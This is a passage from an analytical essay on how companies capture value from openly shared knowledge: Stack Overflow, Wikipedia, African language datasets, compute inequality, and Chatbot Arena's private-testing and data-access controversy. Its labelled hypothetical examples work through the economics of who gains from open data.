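The public would have lost little if chatbots had taken over only questions that Stack Overflow had already answered many times, and some evidence supports this. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research finding that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 per cent to 54 per cent.

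Those are shares of a total that was shrinking fast. Advanced questions declined more slowly than easy ones, but if the Python proportions held for the whole site, they still fell from roughly 17,000 a month in 2022 to fewer than 2,000 in December 2025, when the site received 3,314 questions of all kinds. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had earlier found no change in the votes that posts received, which suggests that the early losses included good posts as well as poor ones.

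These studies measure the effect of chatbots, but the argument about capture concerns the effect of copying. A chatbot trained only on manuals and public code might also have drawn programmers away from Stack Overflow. Companies did use the site's content. Han and colleagues note that the makers of LLaMA, Meta's language model, reported training on data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, and that OpenAI formed a partnership with the site in 2024. Activity fell more for widely used programming languages, where models had more text to learn from. But those languages also have more manuals and public code, so the pattern cannot show how much Stack Overflow's posts contributed.

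A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot in ten seconds benefits, but other people lose out because the exchange stays with the chatbot's owner and never becomes a public page they can find. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from public to private hands. This shift also leaves rival developers with less open data for training their models.

### Wikipedia's readers and crawlers

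Wikipedia's losses are smaller. Human page views across all languages were 8 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2024, and the average fall in the first five months of 2026 was 11.7 per cent, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli. In May 2026 people viewed 12.4 billion pages, the lowest monthly figure since the current records began in 2015. Automated visitors produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*, but views by crawlers that identify themselves fell from a peak of 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion in March 2026.

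Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan isolated one cause of the fall in readers. In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results. Most readers of the German and French Wikipedias did not get them by default until 2025. The researchers matched about half a million English articles with their German versions, did the same with French, and compared monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 per cent relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that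 Google disputes the study's measure of search visits.

Other changes had weakened Wikipedia before AI search arrived. New registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Henner thinks AI summaries have sped up the site's troubles but doubts they are the main cause, because younger people scroll through short items instead of reading encyclopaedia articles. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites an analysis of page views that found only minor recent drops in some scientific subjects and left the direct effect of language models uncertain.

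The evidence that Wikipedia is losing contributions, as opposed to readers, is weaker still. Henner reports that edits rose by 37 per cent while registrations fell, so the drop in newcomers has not yet reduced editing, though the work may depend on fewer people. On the discussion site Reddit, Google's AI Overviews appear to have increased participation. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which the numbers of comments and commenters rose, and suggest that this may be because the summaries link to Reddit unusually often.

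These results may not carry over to African speech data. Few people come across a Kinyarwanda dataset while looking something up, and volunteers mostly record sentences to support their language or meet others. A commercial assistant that speaks Kinyarwanda would not draw them away as ChatGPT drew programmers from Stack Overflow. But volunteers could still become discouraged by it if they felt they were working for a company without pay, and funders could conclude from it that the language no longer needed help.

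### Companies' use of Masakhane's datasets

Critics have offered little public evidence about commercial use of Masakhane's data. Birhane and colleagues named no product. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen said in general terms that language models have trained on the datasets, but they did not establish how much the data improved a particular product or what that product earned. To show capture, someone would need to identify a system, confirm that its maker used a Masakhane dataset, and compare the maker's gain with what the contributors received.

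Companies may have used the data even though there is little evidence of it. Meta made its disclosure about LLaMA when some developers still listed their training data. Han and colleagues describe how the leading developers later began keeping that information private. Outsiders can therefore seldom check whether a commercial model was trained on a set of Hausa news articles. Even where a licence requires credit, a community can hardly insist on it without knowing who used the data.

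The computing power that Google provided and the grants that Google.org and Microsoft helped to award are real benefits. But they supported research and new projects and were not a share of sales of a product built with Masakhane's data, so they do not show how any commercial gain was divided.

### Worse off than what?

Even with full figures, people could disagree about whether a community had lost anything, because the answer depends on the baseline. The community's current position could be compared with its position before it shared the data, with the position it would be in if only it could use the data, or with what it would have received under a fair division of whatever the sharing produced.

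In an invented example, a cooperative of Luo speakers runs a small dictation service that is worth $40,000 a year to the community, counting both its earnings and its usefulness. The cooperative publishes its recordings, and a company uses them to build a better service. The cooperative loses most of its customers, and its service is now worth only $10,000 a year to the community. Speakers get $100,000 a year of value from the company's service beyond what they pay for it, and the company makes a profit of $400,000. The community now gets a total of $110,000 a year from the two services.

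| Baseline | What the community would have | Result with $110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | $40,000 | $70,000 better off |
| Only the community can use the data, and it finds money to improve its service | $140,000 | $30,000 worse off |
| Only the community can use the data, and it finds no money | $40,000 | $70,000 better off |
| Fair division, if fair means half the gain | $275,000 | $165,000 short |
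| Fair division, if fair means a tenth of the gain | $87,000 | $23,000 ahead |

The last two rows start from the total gain of $470,000, which is the company's $400,000 plus the community's extra $70,000. Someone who thinks the recordings and the engineering mattered equally might want to split it in half, while someone who thinks the company did nine-tenths of the work would conclude that the community got more than its due. The community's total also doesn't show that the people who ran the cooperative are worse off, even where Luo speakers in general are better off.

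People on different sides of the dispute tend to use different baselines. In the four-premise argument, the baseline is the community's position before it shared anything. For Māori speakers who want to build their own tools, it is a world where the data stays with them, and how appealing that is depends on whether they can find the money and staff to use the data. Okorie and Marivate object that companies sell products back to the communities of unpaid voice donors. Their complaint is about fair division, so it would apply even if every speaker were glad to have the product.

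A company can capture the benefits of shared data without making anyone poorer. In the example, the community is $70,000 a year better off, but the company takes 85 per cent of the gain from recordings it did not make. To defend that split, the company would have to show that its engineers, computers and customers accounted for most of the gain.

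## Why equal access produces unequal gains

Two organisations can download the same speech recordings and earn very different amounts from them. Turning the recordings into a product that people use takes complementary resources, the things an organisation must combine with data to get value from it, such as compute, skilled staff, capital and access to customers.

Most of the gain from free data goes to whoever holds the resources that are still scarce. Ordinary users benefit only as far as competition forces those holders to pass the gain on. Similarly, if flour became free, the owners of ovens would gain, unless there were so many ovens that competition lowered the price of bread.

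### Teece on who profits from innovation

This argument is older than modern AI. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, economist David Teece's revision of a 1986 article, uses it to explain why companies that invent something often lose the profits to imitators. One of its main examples is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI introduced it to the United States in 1973. The machine was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. A 1977 American rule requiring official approval for expensive hospital purchases had also shrunk the market. In 1979 EMI's engineer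 Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business that year left the company in need of a rescuer.

Whether an inventor loses out in this way depends first on how easily others can copy the invention. Strong patents or secrets give the inventor time to build or hire whatever it lacks. Where copying is easy, the outcome depends on the complementary assets. Some are generic, such as ordinary machinery for making running shoes, and an inventor can get them from many suppliers. Others are specialised, such as a distribution network suited to the product. In the rare case where anyone can copy the invention and established firms monopolise the specialised assets, Teece thinks those firms could take all the profit.

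A community that releases a dataset under CC0 deliberately makes it as easy as possible to copy. EMI wanted to stop General Electric from copying the scanner, whereas Masakhane publishes its work so that others will use it. Teece's theory can therefore predict who is likely to profit from an open dataset, but it does not show that the people who shared it failed to achieve their aims.

The theory also suggests that compute may matter less than critics suppose. Anyone with money can rent AI chips by the hour, which makes them more like shoe machinery than a distribution network. A small cooperative may have trouble finding that money, but even with it, the cooperative could not easily rent the distribution of a company that already supplies the keyboard on millions of phones.

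Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, extends the reasoning to deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Much of the software is open source, so to gain an advantage a user needs something that rivals lack, such as a distinct product and plenty of good training data. By that logic, people who hold the only good recordings of Luo own a scarce complement to the free software, but the recordings stop being scarce once they are published.

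### The paradox of open

Some campaigners for openness have reached a similar conclusion. Looking back on almost twenty years in the movement, Keller and Tarkowski (2021) concluded in *The Paradox of Open* that openness is "both a challenge to concentrations of power and its enabler". Wikipedia, for example, competes with commercial encyclopaedias but also improves Google's search results. They write that open resources mostly add to the power of "those with the best means to make use of them", a passage that Downes highlights in a commentary on the essay, also titled *The Paradox of Open*.

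In *Misunderestimating openness*, James Boyle, a law professor who sat on the founding board of Creative Commons, objects to judging openness by whether the powerful gain more from it, since they gain more than the powerless from almost anything. Boyle asks instead, "Is open better or worse than closed in such an environment?" Boyle expects the division between the data-rich and the data-poor to become a major source of inequality, and argues that open datasets help newcomers enter the market. Boyle would address the dominance of large platforms through competition law, rules that make services work together, and better privacy regulation.

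The objection has force for African languages. If nobody published recordings, a large company could pay to collect its own, while a researcher in Nairobi might have none, so closing the data could widen the gap between them. But the objection is weaker where the company could not easily replace the community's data, such as old recordings of speakers who have since died.

There are also options besides open and closed access. Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023) keeps Keller and Tarkowski's original claim but proposes ordinary open access for some material, such as public data that contains no personal information, and stronger collective rules where open access is not enough.

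### Okorie and Omino's two stories

The legal scholars Okorie and Omino (2025) make the same complaint about standard open licences in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*. They illustrate it with two stories that are based on conversations with data scientists, linguists and start-ups across Africa between 2019 and 2024, but are not documented cases.

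The first begins with Kelebogile, who makes educational videos in Setswana and whose laptop keeps autocorrecting her words into English. She joins a linguist, a translator and Masana, a data scientist with a start-up. They work with colleagues in several countries to label text in 20 African languages, using their own money and a grant. The funder puts the resulting dataset under CC0. Soon afterwards, a global technology company uses it to build and sell a translation tool that local schools, community centres and Masana's start-up cannot afford.

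In the second story, Nthenya and Lungati work with Kenyan farmers on Mkulima, a collection of labelled crop photographs. Their grant will run out, and the funder expects the project to support itself. A licence that forbids commercial use and adaptation would keep large companies from selling products based on the photographs, but it would also stop others from improving the data or building tools with it. A licence that asks only for credit would leave the project as exposed as Kelebogile's. Neither licence would bring in money. While Nthenya and Lungati write funding proposals, a better-resourced company could finish a product and sell it to the farmers who took the pictures.

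Okorie and Omino argue that giving all users the same terms is inequitable when their circumstances differ so much. They draw on *Blind SA*, a South African case about a copyright law that required everyone to get permission before adapting a book. The rule was much harder on people who could not read print, because they needed adapted copies, and the Constitutional Court held that the law could not treat all readers as if they were in the same situation. Okorie and Omino infer that a data licence should require more from users with more resources. Their own licence requires users in richer countries to give something back.

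The comparison with *Blind SA* is imperfect. The copyright rule kept blind readers from the books, whereas an open licence gives Masana the same files as the technology company. Masana lacks the means to use them, a problem the licence did not cause and cannot solve alone. The first story also depends on the company having no competitors. CC0 would let a second company build a cheaper translation tool from the same text, so schools would suffer only if nobody with enough compute and staff thought it worth doing. That is quite possible for a language whose speakers have little money to spend.

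### A cooperative and a firm with the same corpus

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. A cooperative and a firm each train a speech product on the same corpus, and the firm has 1,000 times as much compute. Suppose that the value of each product follows this rule:

value = k × compute^b

The firm and the cooperative have the same data, so k is the same for both. The exponent b sets how quickly value grows with compute. If b were 1, doubling the compute would double the value, and if b were 0, extra compute would make no difference. The firm's product is worth 1,000^b times as much as the cooperative's, so the firm's share of the combined value is 1,000^b ÷ (1,000^b + 1).

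| b | Value of the firm's product, as a multiple of the cooperative's | Firm's share of the combined value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 97% |

At b = 0.3, the firm uses 1,000 times as much compute as the cooperative to make a product only eight times as valuable, but it still gets 89 per cent of the total. If the cooperative had ten times as much compute, its product would double in value and the firm's share would fall to 80 per cent.

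So far the cooperative has lost nothing, because the two products could serve different people. Suppose its product would earn $10,000 a year with no competitor, b is 0.3, and the firm now pursues the same users. If users divide between the products in proportion to their value, the cooperative keeps 11 per cent of them and earns $1,120. If it had kept the data to itself, and the firm could not have built anything without that data, the cooperative would still be earning $10,000.

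Publishing may bring in something too, such as a grant or corrections from other users. Call that gain g. Let s be the firm's share from the table, and let m be the proportion of the cooperative's users whom the firm can reach. The cooperative ends up with less than it would have earned by keeping the data when

g < m × s × $10,000

If the firm can reach all the users, publishing must bring in at least $8,880 a year to make up for the loss. If it can reach only half of them, because the rest want a dialect the firm ignores, $4,440 is enough.

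Boyle's point about alternatives changes the result considerably. Suppose the firm could use other recordings to build a product worth a fifth as much. It would win 61 per cent of the users even if the cooperative published nothing, and the cooperative would earn $3,860. Publishing would reduce this to $1,120, a loss of $2,740 instead of $8,880. A community gains little by withholding data that others can easily replace.

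The value of b is a guess, and real products do not follow such a neat curve. A speech recogniser may be useless until its makers have spent a certain amount on training, which would leave the cooperative with nothing to sell. But users may stay with a local product because they trust it. The figures also leave out any gain to speakers from the better product.

### How an early lead grows

The example describes a single round of competition, but a lead in one round can help a firm in the next. For example, Open Future points out that companies with enough resources can combine a local collection with other material to produce something better than the local data alone would allow. Recordings of related languages can help because a model can apply some of what it learns from one language to another. If the extra material doubled the value of the firm's product in the example, the firm's share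 would rise from 89 to 94 per cent.

Speed also matters. Open Future argues that commercial products reach African users sooner than local ones can, and may fill the market before local developers have used the data. But EMI was first with the scanner and still lost, and according to Teece, Royal Crown was the first to sell a diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi quickly copied it. Being first helps a company that already has the other resources, while a cooperative without them may only show larger companies that customers exist.

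Those companies often already have customers. Teece quotes a participant in the American computer trade of the 1980s who complained that many manufacturers could not get shelf space and that the profit and power lay with distributors. A company that adds Luo to an assistant already on people's phones does not need a new way to reach them, while the cooperative must persuade each person to find and install its app.

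A product's developer learns what to fix from users' corrections and failed requests. The company usually keeps these records to itself, as chatbot companies do with programmers' questions. This gives the company an advantage only if it acts on what it learns, and its engineers may not spend much time on a language with few paying customers.

### The gap in compute and research capacity

A thousandfold difference in compute is modest by current standards. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (GPUs) at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. A firm with 4,000 GPUs would have a thousand times as many. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI compute equals 17.1 million H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, and has more than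 tripled every year since 2022.

Ownership of AI compute is increasingly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. But owners rent much of this capacity to others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together were probably using less than half.

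Africa has about a fifth of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to an industry association report described by ITWeb. The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* cites an analyst's estimate that the continent has roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute. TechAfrica News (2026) reports a forecast that African data-centre capacity will triple by 2030 while the world's quadruples, so new building would not close the gap by then.

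A team in Kampala can rent chips in Europe, so its budget matters more than where the data centres are. In *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*, Tsado and Lee (2024) looked at 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that Lee co-founded. One per cent had suitable chips in their offices. Another 4 per cent could pay for cloud access, but most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month, enough for about two hours a day on an ageing chip. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or Google's free Colab service. Tsado and Lee estimated that a developer in a rich country could adjust a model every half hour during training, while an African developer might wait up to six days. Both were campaigning for investment in African computing, and their figures are now two years old.

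Universities had been falling behind companies for some time before that. Open Future cites a 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that purely academic teams were increasingly under-represented in the kinds of research that need the most compute. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI went straight into industry. In 2025, industry produced 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI classed as notable and academia produced one, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI's list is selective and favours models that set records or attract many citations.

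Universities seldom build the leading foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, but they still publish much of the research on them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers on foundation models from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 industrial ones, or roughly eight papers per academic institution and nine per industrial one. Google and Microsoft published more than any other institution.

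### Open models and cheap adaptation

A small team can avoid paying for initial training, the most expensive stage, by downloading an open-weight model. The developer of such a model has published the numbers the model learned in training. The team can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a much smaller dataset of its own. Free tools also lower the cost, as NVIDIA's did for the students who trained the Kinyarwanda recogniser.

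Better data can also make up for a smaller model. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. If the same holds for African languages, people who can tell good Hausa text from bad have an advantage that compute does not easily replace. In the example, that would lower b and the firm's share.

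The firm can download open models too, but the weaker side gains proportionally more from them. Suppose a free model adds $50,000 to the value of each product in the example, with b still at 0.3. The cooperative's product rises from $10,000 to $60,000, the firm's from $79,000 to $129,000, and the firm's share of the total falls from 89 to 68 per cent. The cooperative is far better off, but the firm remains well ahead and may still attract most of the users.

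Small teams that use open-weight models depend on companies that can stop releasing them. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing AI on two Namibian languages, notes that Llama 4 was Meta's last open-weight release and that the company's leading model is now closed. Small teams have other choices, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has a permissive licence. A project that built its tools on Llama can keep its current version but has no claim on Meta's later improvements.

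### Local models against the leading general ones

Specialised models have had an advantage on African languages in the past. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026), a survey of the field's last decade, cites 2022 research on models that covered more than a hundred languages. These models handled less-resourced languages poorly until researchers fine-tuned them for those languages. This is good evidence that local data and effort improved the models of that time, but we can infer little from it about today's general models, which are far larger and can often work in a language without separate fine-tuning.

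More recent scores show a gap between languages, but they also come from models that developers have since replaced. Marivate reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest proprietary model tested, averaged 59 per cent on AfroBench, a set of tests in 64 African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 did fairly well on African languages on average, though every model it tested did better in English. Gemini 2.0 was nearly as good at identifying the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but translation was harder.

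Neither result shows whether a local model would do better than a general one, or whether the difference between them is growing. That would take repeated tests of both kinds of model on the same tasks. The Namibian plan would provide one such comparison, for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. It lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with open-weight models and translation systems that the project would run on its own hardware. One purpose is to find out whether Namibia could rely on models it runs itself. Some of the translation systems support neither language, so the testers would set them to a related language, such as Tswana, and check whether the output contained any real Oshiwambo words. The plan contains no results, and the direction of the gap is still unknown.

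Even if local models won every such test, most languages would still not have one. Of Africa's 2,144 languages, at least 150 have some form of speech recognition, but only 20 have a regional large language model, by Marivate's count. For the rest, a general model may be the only one available, even if it performs poorly.

Such comparisons depend on people who know the languages well enough to recognise answers that are fluent but wrong, and Marivate argues that these people are now as much of a bottleneck as training data. Marivate also reports that the people who label data and check models' answers often do so without pay. Teece's reasoning implies that their scarcity should benefit them, but a scarce skill brings in money only if the people who have it can refuse to supply it.

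## Unequal access to Chatbot Arena, a site built on public votes

Millions of people judge chatbots' answers without pay on the website Chatbot Arena. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the group LMSYS launched it in May 2023. The organisers renamed it LMArena in 2025, when they formed a company, and Arena in 2026. AI companies cite its ranking when they launch models and receive many of the prompts that users type. Anyone can download an openly licensed African dataset in full, but developers have had very unequal access to what Arena's users produce.

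### From votes to a ranking

In each "battle" on Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt and two anonymous models answer it. The user votes for one answer or declares a tie, then learns which models wrote them. LMSYS (2024) explained that published tests lose their value because models train on most of the internet, including the test questions. New prompts from real people are harder to prepare for.

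Simply counting wins would favour a model that had faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports players. It gives each competitor *i* a strength πᵢ, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The software calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 75 of 100 battles, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. If B's strength is 1, A's must be 3, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) is 75 per cent, and C's must be two-thirds. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 82 per cent of the time, although the two have never been compared. Arena converts strengths into points, with 400 points for every tenfold difference in strength, so A leads B by 191 points. A model with a 17-point lead over another would win about 52 per cent of their battles.

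### Private tests and unequal data

The main evidence of unequal treatment comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. Its sources included published votes, the leaderboard's history, prompts that the Canadian AI company Cohere received for its own models, and 5,800 battles the researchers collected from the site in early 2025.

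The researchers found that some companies entered several versions of an unreleased model under invented names, saw how each scored, and published only the one they preferred. Meta privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

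Each battle also gives developers a new prompt from a real user. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the site sends to that model, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers had to rely on public releases or ask the organisers for 20 per cent of the data from its battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7 per cent combined. Another 41 models that met a stricter definition of open source shared 8.9 per cent. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8 per cent, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit labs. The researchers based these figures on how often each developer's models appeared in battles, so they do not show what any company kept or used.

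Private testing was one cause of the imbalance. When Cohere experimented by testing three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. The organisers also showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3 per cent.

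Retiring models also made access unequal. The organisers officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing, including 89 per cent of the open-source models, 88 per cent of the open-weight ones and 80 per cent of the proprietary ones. A retired model gets no new prompts, and its score can become misleading because the questions change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024, so a model retired before then keeps a score based largely on other languages.

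To test whether the data was useful, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose the better answer.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
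|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard closely resembles the extra training data because the organisers selected its prompts from those users had typed into the site. The experiment therefore measured how much practice on Arena's questions helps with other Arena questions. This practice helped a great deal, but MMLU scores fell slightly. In addition, 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

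Singh and colleagues thought companies were probably using the data to raise their scores, but they did not identify a company doing so. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, give Google's Gemma as an example of a model trained on conversations from the site.

### Why testing many variants pays

A company can gain from private tests even if its variants are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. If a company tests *N* variants and publishes the highest score, it will usually publish a lucky one. In symbols, with β̂ for a measured score,

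E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

which means that the best of several measured scores is higher on average than any one of them. With 27 equally good variants, the top score is on average about two standard deviations above their true level.

The standard deviation shrinks as the number of votes grows. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's measured win rate is typically about 1.6 percentage points away from the true one. Each percentage point is worth about 7 Arena points, so the standard deviation is about 11 points. After 3,000 votes, it is about 6 points. The table ignores ties and assumes that the variants are equally good.

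| Variants tested | Luck in the top score, in standard deviations | Extra points after 1,000 votes each | Extra points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

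The second test is closer to what companies do, because real variants differ from one another. A developer might make one version chattier and another more concise, then learn from the votes which style users like. The published score then benefits from both luck and a real difference in popularity. A competitor that enters only one version gets neither advantage, and could rank lower even if its models were better on average.

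### The organisers' reply

Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose newest model then ranked 19th on the site, according to The Logic. The paper discloses that Cohere had entered models on the site and that the investigation began when one of them seemed to appear too rarely. The site's organisers had just formed a company and expected to sell evaluations to AI labs.

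LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the findings:

- **Open models.** LMArena put their share at 40.9 per cent and accused the paper of counting only 8.8 per cent. This is mostly a disagreement over categories. The paper's 8.9 per cent covers only fully open-source models, and adding its 29.7 per cent for open-weight models gives 38.6 per cent.
- **The gain from private tests.** LMArena objected that a claimed gain of over 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. The objection is fair. The paper is also inconsistent, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.
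- **Identical models.** The scores of the two copies had overlapping margins of error, so LMArena considered the difference ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise.
- **Favouritism.** LMArena said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including models for images, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the picture of Cohere as an outsider, but it does not show that small labs knew they could do the same.
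- **Secrecy.** LMArena pointed out that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules did describe anonymous testing and private results. They did not tell developers that they could test many variants of one model at once.
- **The training experiment.** ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so LMArena denied that the result applied to the live site. The paper answers that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on very similar questions. The experiment makes an advantage on the live site likely without showing how large it is.

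LMArena added that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because users preferred this. It also defended private testing as a way for companies to find the version people like best.

New votes do reduce the effect of luck. If a variant gained 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and then received 2,000 new ones, its overall score would be only about 7 points too high. But the rejected variants would still be hidden. The programmer Simon Willison thought the reply avoided this point, since a company could still test dozens of models and publish only the winner's score.

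The model Meta entered publicly caused a separate dispute. In April 2025 the organisers said Meta should have made clear that the Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, they released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the version that the public could download.

### Changes to the rules

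Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena has fully adopted only the simplest.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no published limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such requirement |
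| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions |
| List all retired models | Adopted in June 2025 |

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, stated that everyone could test multiple variants. It also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July, up from the 20 per cent promised in the 2024 policy. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, promises to publish only "portions" of the data. It guarantees that at least a fifth of battles will be between public models, so up to four-fifths can include an unreleased one.

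The organisers also changed how they calculate and display scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 they began giving less weight to battles involving models that appear very often. In September they began labelling models that had been through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. These changes make the ranking more reliable but do not help small labs that receive fewer prompts.

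### From university project to company

In 2024 the site ran entirely on donated money and computing credits, which LMSYS described as having "no strings attached". The organisers announced a company in April 2025 and argued that it would give them the resources to fix an unreliable site. They had not decided how it would make money, but LMArena noted that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation to speed up their work.

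A month later LMArena raised $100 million. Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, one of the investors, said in the announcement that the company was building "one of the most valuable data assets in AI". The University of California's investment office helped lead the round, so the university system that had hosted the project gained a stake in its profits.

In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. According to the company's *New Product*, customers get a detailed analysis of how their models perform with the public, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. The company promised to keep the leaderboard free and to apply the same method to every public model, whether or not its developer was a customer.

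LMArena (2026) announced that investors valued the business at $1.7 billion in January 2026, nearly three times its value after its first funding round. By June, annualised revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December. This figure projects recent sales over a full year, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use and have not committed to spending the same again. In October, Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026) reported a further $200 million investment at a $3.1 billion valuation.

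Arena now earns its income from paid work for some of the companies it ranks, which creates a conflict of interest. Bansal and Maini raised this problem about Scale AI, which sells training data to model developers and also evaluates their models. They proposed that evaluators publish their financial ties. Nobody has shown that Arena raises the scores of paying customers, and it would have a strong reason not to, since companies would stop paying for a ranking that nobody trusted. But because Arena depends on the largest labs, it also has little incentive to restrict their private tests.

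### Judging the exchange

In return for their votes, people can use leading models free, sometimes before release, and see a public ranking that helps them choose between products. Researchers have also received large sets of prompts and votes. When Scale AI launched a rival leaderboard with unpaid voters, its product manager told Bloomberg that contributors regarded access as a perk, because the same models could cost hundreds of dollars a month.

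Voters also have real influence over the ranking they came to help produce. If enough of them prefer a new model's answers, the model rises, whatever its developer or Arena wants. The charge of co-optation therefore doesn't hold for the ranking itself. Private testing is a partial exception, because the results of votes on a rejected variant go to the developer and never appear on the leaderboard.

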